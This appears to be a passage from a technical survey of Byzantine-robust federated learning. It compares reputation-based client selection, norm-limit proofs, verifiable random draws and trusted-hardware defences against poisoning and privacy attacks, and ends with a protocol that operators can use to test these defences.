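Uniform random selection picks a known attacker as often as any other client. *Shielding Federated Learning* (Wan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with a toy case of 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, where the server selects 10 per round. One server selects at random and discards every malicious update, leaving seven honest updates on average. Another selects 10 honest clients every time. The first server's model learned more slowly and ended about 5 per cent less accurate.

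Both servers knew exactly which clients were malicious, so the gap measures only the effect of three extra honest updates per round. A server with a good filter could get the same number of honest updates by drawing 14 clients instead of 10. Using past rounds to select clients avoids that extra communication.

In MAB-RFL, the server keeps two counters for each client, B for accepted updates and M for rejected ones. Both start at 1. In each round the server draws a probability p from a Beta(B, M) distribution, whose mean is B/(B + M), and includes the client with probability p. A client has a 91 per cent chance of taking part after nine acceptances and no rejections, and a 9 per cent chance after the reverse.

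With this selection step, a client's chance of taking part, averaged over the random p, is exactly B/(B + M), however wide the spread of the Beta distribution. The wide spread for little-known clients therefore does not give them extra chances, contrary to what Wan and colleagues argue, and the server could use B/(B + M) directly.

The counters are reliable only if the filter that feeds them is accurate. MAB-RFL filters updates with two tests. The first links updates that point in very similar directions and rejects the largest linked group, assuming that coordinated attackers send near-copies while honest updates in a large model are almost perpendicular. The second divides the remaining updates into two clusters and rejects the smaller one, unless the clusters are similar.

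The table shows accuracy on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data with 50 clients. DnC is a filter that keeps no memory of earlier rounds. It looks for outliers along the direction in which the updates vary most and removes as many updates as there are attackers, so the server has to know how many attackers there are. The optimised attack searches for the most harmful update that Krum would accept.

| Malicious share | Attack | MAB-RFL | DnC | Centred clipping | Krum |
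|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 76.3% | 75.3% | 76.6% | 63.4% |
| 30% | Optimised | 70.4% | 70.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 30% | A Little Is Enough | 74.8% | 74.1% | 61.7% | 38.8% |
| 30% | Falsified labels | 75.6% | 67.2% | 61.2% | 47.6% |
| 48% | Optimised | 67.9% | 60.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 48% | A Little Is Enough | 73.7% | 40.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 48% | Falsified labels | 73.8% | 67.5% | 40.4% | 26.8% |

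MAB-RFL did well, but the optimised attack lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6 to 8 points, so Wan and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the attacks had no impact on it there. With 30 per cent of clients malicious, DnC was within a point of MAB-RFL under two of the three attacks, so MAB-RFL's memory of earlier rounds seems to add little in those cases.

The optimised attack was also a weak test of MAB-RFL, because it targeted a different rule. Wan and colleagues adjusted the attack by having half the attackers copy an honest client's update, so that the filter against near-copies removed the honest original as well. Each removal also adds to the honest client's M counter, so attackers who kept copying the same client could gradually push it out of the federation. The paper does not examine this effect.

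### Attackers who first earn trust

A long record of accepted updates protects a client that later starts to attack. Under MAB-RFL, if the server accepts a client's first 40 updates before the attacks begin, it must catch the client 40 times before the client's chance of selection falls to one half.

A year later, the same group addressed this problem in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Their method compares each client's overall record with its record over its last 10 selections and uses whichever is worse. The client with 40 good rounds then has its chance of selection reduced to 50 per cent after five detected attacks. But an attacker who misbehaves in only one of every 10 selections keeps a chance of about 83 per cent, and one whose updates pass the filter is not penalised. The method also invites every client in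 the first 10 rounds to learn how they behave, so a patient attacker can easily build a good record.

Wan and colleagues tested the full defence against ordinary attacks, but not against an attacker that behaves well before attacking. The defence has three parts besides client selection. The server rejects any two updates whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.8, looks for outliers among the rest, and uses a neural network trained on past updates to correct slightly distorted updates. In the main experiments, 15 of 50 clients were malicious, and each result is the mean of three runs.

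Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough* on CIFAR-10, the defence's accuracy fell from 74.8 to 71.6 per cent as the malicious share of clients rose from 10 to 48 per cent, while FLTrust's fell from 72.0 to 46.4 per cent. With extremely uneven data and 30 per cent of clients malicious, the defence reached 53.6 per cent, compared with 54.4 per cent for plain averaging without an attack.

Little of this success came from the memory used in the learned selection. When Wan and colleagues removed that selection and kept the other three parts, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 3.4 points depending on the attack, while removing the outlier filter lowered it by up to 10.5 points. An attacker who knows the similarity limit of 0.8 could add a small amount of different noise to each malicious update to keep the updates' similarity just below the limit. Wan and colleagues did not test such an attack.

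Assumpcao and Villas (2025), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, a paper first presented in 2024, judge whole rounds instead of individual updates. Their scheme, FPP, works as follows:

1. The server picks a group of clients, favouring those with high reputations. Each measures the current model's loss on its own data and reports it.
2. If the average loss exceeds 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server restores the earlier model and multiplies the reputation of everyone who trained in the last round by 0.85.
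3. Otherwise it approves the model and multiplies those reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.
4. The clients that reported the highest losses train next.

The experiments had 12 clients, one of them malicious. In each round, nine clients evaluated the model and six trained it. Without an attack, accuracy was about 80 per cent. FPP came close to that accuracy when the attacker sent noise or reversed its gradient, while accuracy under plain averaging collapsed. A trimmed mean did about as well as FPP under both attacks, but reached only about 60 per cent without an attack. The attacker's reputation stayed around 0.05, and no honest client's fell below 0.85.

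A patient attacker can exploit these settings. A penalty followed by a reward multiplies reputation by 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, so a client that attacks every other time it trains recovers its full reputation after each clean round. It can also raise the loss by 20 per cent in each of several rounds without triggering a rollback, because each approved model becomes the baseline for the next.

False reports are another weakness. With nine evaluators, one client can force a rollback by reporting a loss more than 3.25 times the normal value, which penalizes honest clients. Overstating its loss also makes a client more likely to train. Assumpcao and Villas tested neither tactic. They also leave backdoors, which need not raise the average loss, to future work.

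FPP also depends on most rounds being clean. In the toy case with 15 attackers among 50 clients, 98 per cent of random cohorts of 10 contain at least one attacker. If every attacker did serious damage whenever it trained, the server would discard almost every round until clients' reputations distinguished attackers from honest clients.

Selecting clients by reputation also changes the calculation of cohort size, because the hypergeometric formula assumes that every client is equally likely to take part. A good filter makes the malicious share of the cohort lower than the formula predicts, but the share is higher if attackers keep their reputation while honest clients lose theirs.

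### Checking updates that the server cannot see

Unlike most of the other defences, FPP requires the server to see only the sum of the updates, so it can run alongside secure aggregation. Krum cannot, because it compares every pair of updates. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, note that such rules would need general-purpose secure computation, in which the parties jointly calculate a result on encrypted inputs, and that this becomes too resource-intensive to be practical. FLAME has a version that uses secure computation, but splitting the work among several servers keeps the updates private only if those servers do not share their data with each other.

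A norm limit is much easier to enforce, because each client can show separately that its own update is short enough. In RoFL the procedure is:

1. The server announces a limit, and honest clients clip their own updates to it.
2. Each client sends its masked update with a commitment to every weight. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it.
3. The client adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the committed update satisfies the limit and reveals nothing else about it.
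4. The server checks the proofs and combines the commitments into a commitment to the sum, which it compares with the sum it recovers. A client therefore cannot prove one update and submit another.

The proofs, called Bulletproofs, stay small as models grow because their size increases only with the logarithm of the number of weights. Computing time is the bigger problem. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning: An Overview With Focus on Developing Sybil-based Attacks* (2024), the time to produce and check a proof grows in proportion to the number of weights. With ten million weights instead of one million, a proof would be about a sixth longer but take ten times as long to compute.

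The server also has to set the clipping limit without seeing any norms. Clipping at the cohort's median norm, or adaptive robust clipping, would require clients to reveal their norms or run another protocol.

Lycklama and colleagues tested such a limit against an attacker who knows it. They used handwritten digits, with 30 of 3,383 clients taking part in each round, and CIFAR-10, with 40 of 100. Without a limit, a single client could plant a backdoor in one round by scaling up its update 30 or 100 times. Limits of 4 and 5 stopped this, even when the attacker adapted its training to the limit. One adaptive attack mainly changed weights that honest clients rarely update, and another simulated future rounds to make the backdoor last.

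An attacker present in every round was harder to stop. The limit had to be lowered to 1 on the digits, while 5 was still enough on CIFAR-10, and neither limit reduced ordinary accuracy much. These results hold for backdoors on common inputs, but the limit had little effect on backdoors that used rare inputs, which is consistent with the earlier disagreement between Sun et al. and Wang et al.

An operator who uses secure aggregation can therefore keep every step of the procedure except the distance rule. The record of exclusions then lists only the clients whose proofs failed.

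### A server that rigs the draw

Secure aggregation hides an update only among the others in its cohort, and the server chooses the cohort. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Thai and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to exploit this. A dishonest server can fill the cohort with clients it controls, plus one victim, and subtract the updates it already knows from the sum. Or it can run two rounds with the same model and the same honest clients, except that it leaves the victim out of one. In the example, the updates of all five honest clients sum to (4.8, 0.5). Without the fifth client the sum is (3.8, 0.2), and the difference, (1, 0.3), is that client's update. In practice the result is approximate, because training has a random element.

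They tested the two-round version on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients and cohorts of six, after the model had converged. The server used the victim's approximate model to guess whether particular images had been in the victim's training data. It was right 74.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, and 92 per cent of the time for one class of image.

The remedy is to take the draw out of the server's hands. Nguyen and colleagues do this with a verifiable random function, which turns an input and a client's secret key into an unpredictable number, along with a proof that the client calculated it correctly:

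1. Every client registers a public key, and the server publishes a fingerprint of the complete list on a blockchain.
2. In each round, everyone derives the same random input from recent blocks.
3. Each client feeds this input into its function. If the resulting number falls below a threshold, the client is in the cohort and sends the server its proof.
4. The server publishes a fingerprint of the cohort, and a client that the server has left out can post its proof to force its inclusion.

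The server can no longer single out a victim. With a million clients and a selection ratio of 0.01, the calculation took the server 5.8 seconds per round on one processor core and each client 0.03 seconds.

The protection still requires many honest clients, since a server that registers enough fake clients will sometimes get the cohort its operator wants by chance. The cohort size also becomes random, because each client participates or not based on its own number, independently of the others. This variation hardly matters with a million clients, but with 100 clients and an average cohort of 10, about 12 per cent of rounds would have fewer than the seven updates that Krum needs to tolerate two attackers. The threshold therefore has to be high enough to allow for this variation.

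A verifiable uniform draw also rules out selection by reputation. *AdRo-FL* (Hossain, Aljoby and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which each client reports a signed score for its expected usefulness, and a verifiable draw picks the cohort from the top 80 per cent. The paper reports training up to 1.85 times faster than with selection methods that lack this protection. The score combines the client's loss, the size of its gradient and its number of examples. Malicious clients can still overstate their usefulness to raise their share of the pool, because the signature only proves who reported the score. If 20 per cent of clients are malicious and all of them enter the top 80 per cent, they make up 25 per cent of the pool.

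Trusted hardware, which runs the server's program in a sealed part of the processor, can also hide updates while still allowing distance rules. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is not enough on its own, because the machine's operator can block messages from chosen clients, or restore the sealed program to an earlier state and repeat the draw until the operator likes the result.

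Krum is particularly exposed, because its output is one client's complete update. The operator can find out whose update it was by repeating the round and leaving out a different client each time. Wu and colleagues treat any change in the output as proof that the missing client's update had been selected, but leaving out one of the selected client's neighbours also changes the scores and can change which update Krum selects. With plain averaging, the operator can calculate a client's update without guessing, by repeating the round once without that client and comparing the two averages.

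Wu and colleagues propose running several such servers that keep a shared record, so that none can secretly repeat a step. Before aggregation, more than half of them must also confirm which updates arrived. This works as long as most of the servers are honest.

### Participants who read the shared model

Discarding an attacker's update does not stop the attacker from reading the model. A participant that sees two successive models can calculate the aggregate update between them, and if it trains honestly, it will also earn an excellent reputation.

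The selection rule affects how much an attacker can learn about other clients' updates. Under plain averaging with a cohort of two, the attacker can double the average and subtract its own update to recover the other client's update exactly. In a cohort of 50, it can recover only the sum of the other 49 updates. Krum removes this protection because it changes the model by a single client's update, whatever the cohort size, and every participant that receives the next model can read that update. Multi-Krum and norm clipping still mix several updates together.

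The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives a rough idea of the possible damage. Their attacker was the server, but it used only an approximation of one client's model and similar data to practice on. A participant under Krum could have both. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because participants see the result after aggregation. Larger cohorts reduce each client's exposure. Noise that clients add before sending their updates also reduces it, but makes malicious updates harder to distinguish.

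### A test protocol

Published rankings are a poor guide to how the rules will perform in a new federation, so an operator should test the chosen combination on data like its own before relying on it. The operator should first run a baseline without attackers, with the same cohort size and number of rounds as the attacked runs. Without such a baseline, the cause of a failure is unclear, as it was in the experiments of Ginanjar and colleagues.

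Tests should cover a low share of malicious clients, the stated maximum and a share slightly above it, because some rules weaken gradually and others fail all at once. They also need at least two levels of unevenness in the clients' data, one of them as close as possible to that of the real clients. Each rule should be tested against at least one attack by someone who knows how it works.

| Rule | An adaptive attack to include |
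|---|---|
| Random draw | Attackers answer every invitation and act only when they form a majority |
| Norm limit | Attackers train within the limit and push the same way in every round |
| Krum or Multi-Krum | Attackers send near-copies close to the honest average |
| Filter by direction | Attackers keep their angle within the honest range |
| Reputation | Attackers behave well, then attack occasionally; some copy an honest client to discredit it |
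| Rollback after a rise in loss | Attackers report false losses |

A single run per setting is not enough. If a combination fails in one run out of five, three runs all succeed about half the time, and ten runs about 11 per cent of the time. Even careful set-ups can give different results. The two papers by Wan and colleagues used the same attack, number of clients and model design, and only slightly different amounts of data. With 20 per cent of clients malicious, Krum reached 56 per cent on CIFAR-10 in one paper and 10 per cent in the other.

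Three shares of malicious clients, two levels of uneven data, three attacks and five random seeds make 90 attacked runs, and the baselines add 10 more. If that is too many to run, dropping a crude attack seems better than dropping the repeated runs or the adaptive attack.

Besides accuracy and attack success, the operator should measure how often the server excludes honest clients, which is possible in a simulation because the experimenter knows which clients are honest. For Multi-Krum in the eight-client example, this rate was two in six, or 33 per cent. The operator should also break the rate down by client, because an average of 5 per cent may mean that every honest client is excluded occasionally or that one in 20 is excluded from every round.
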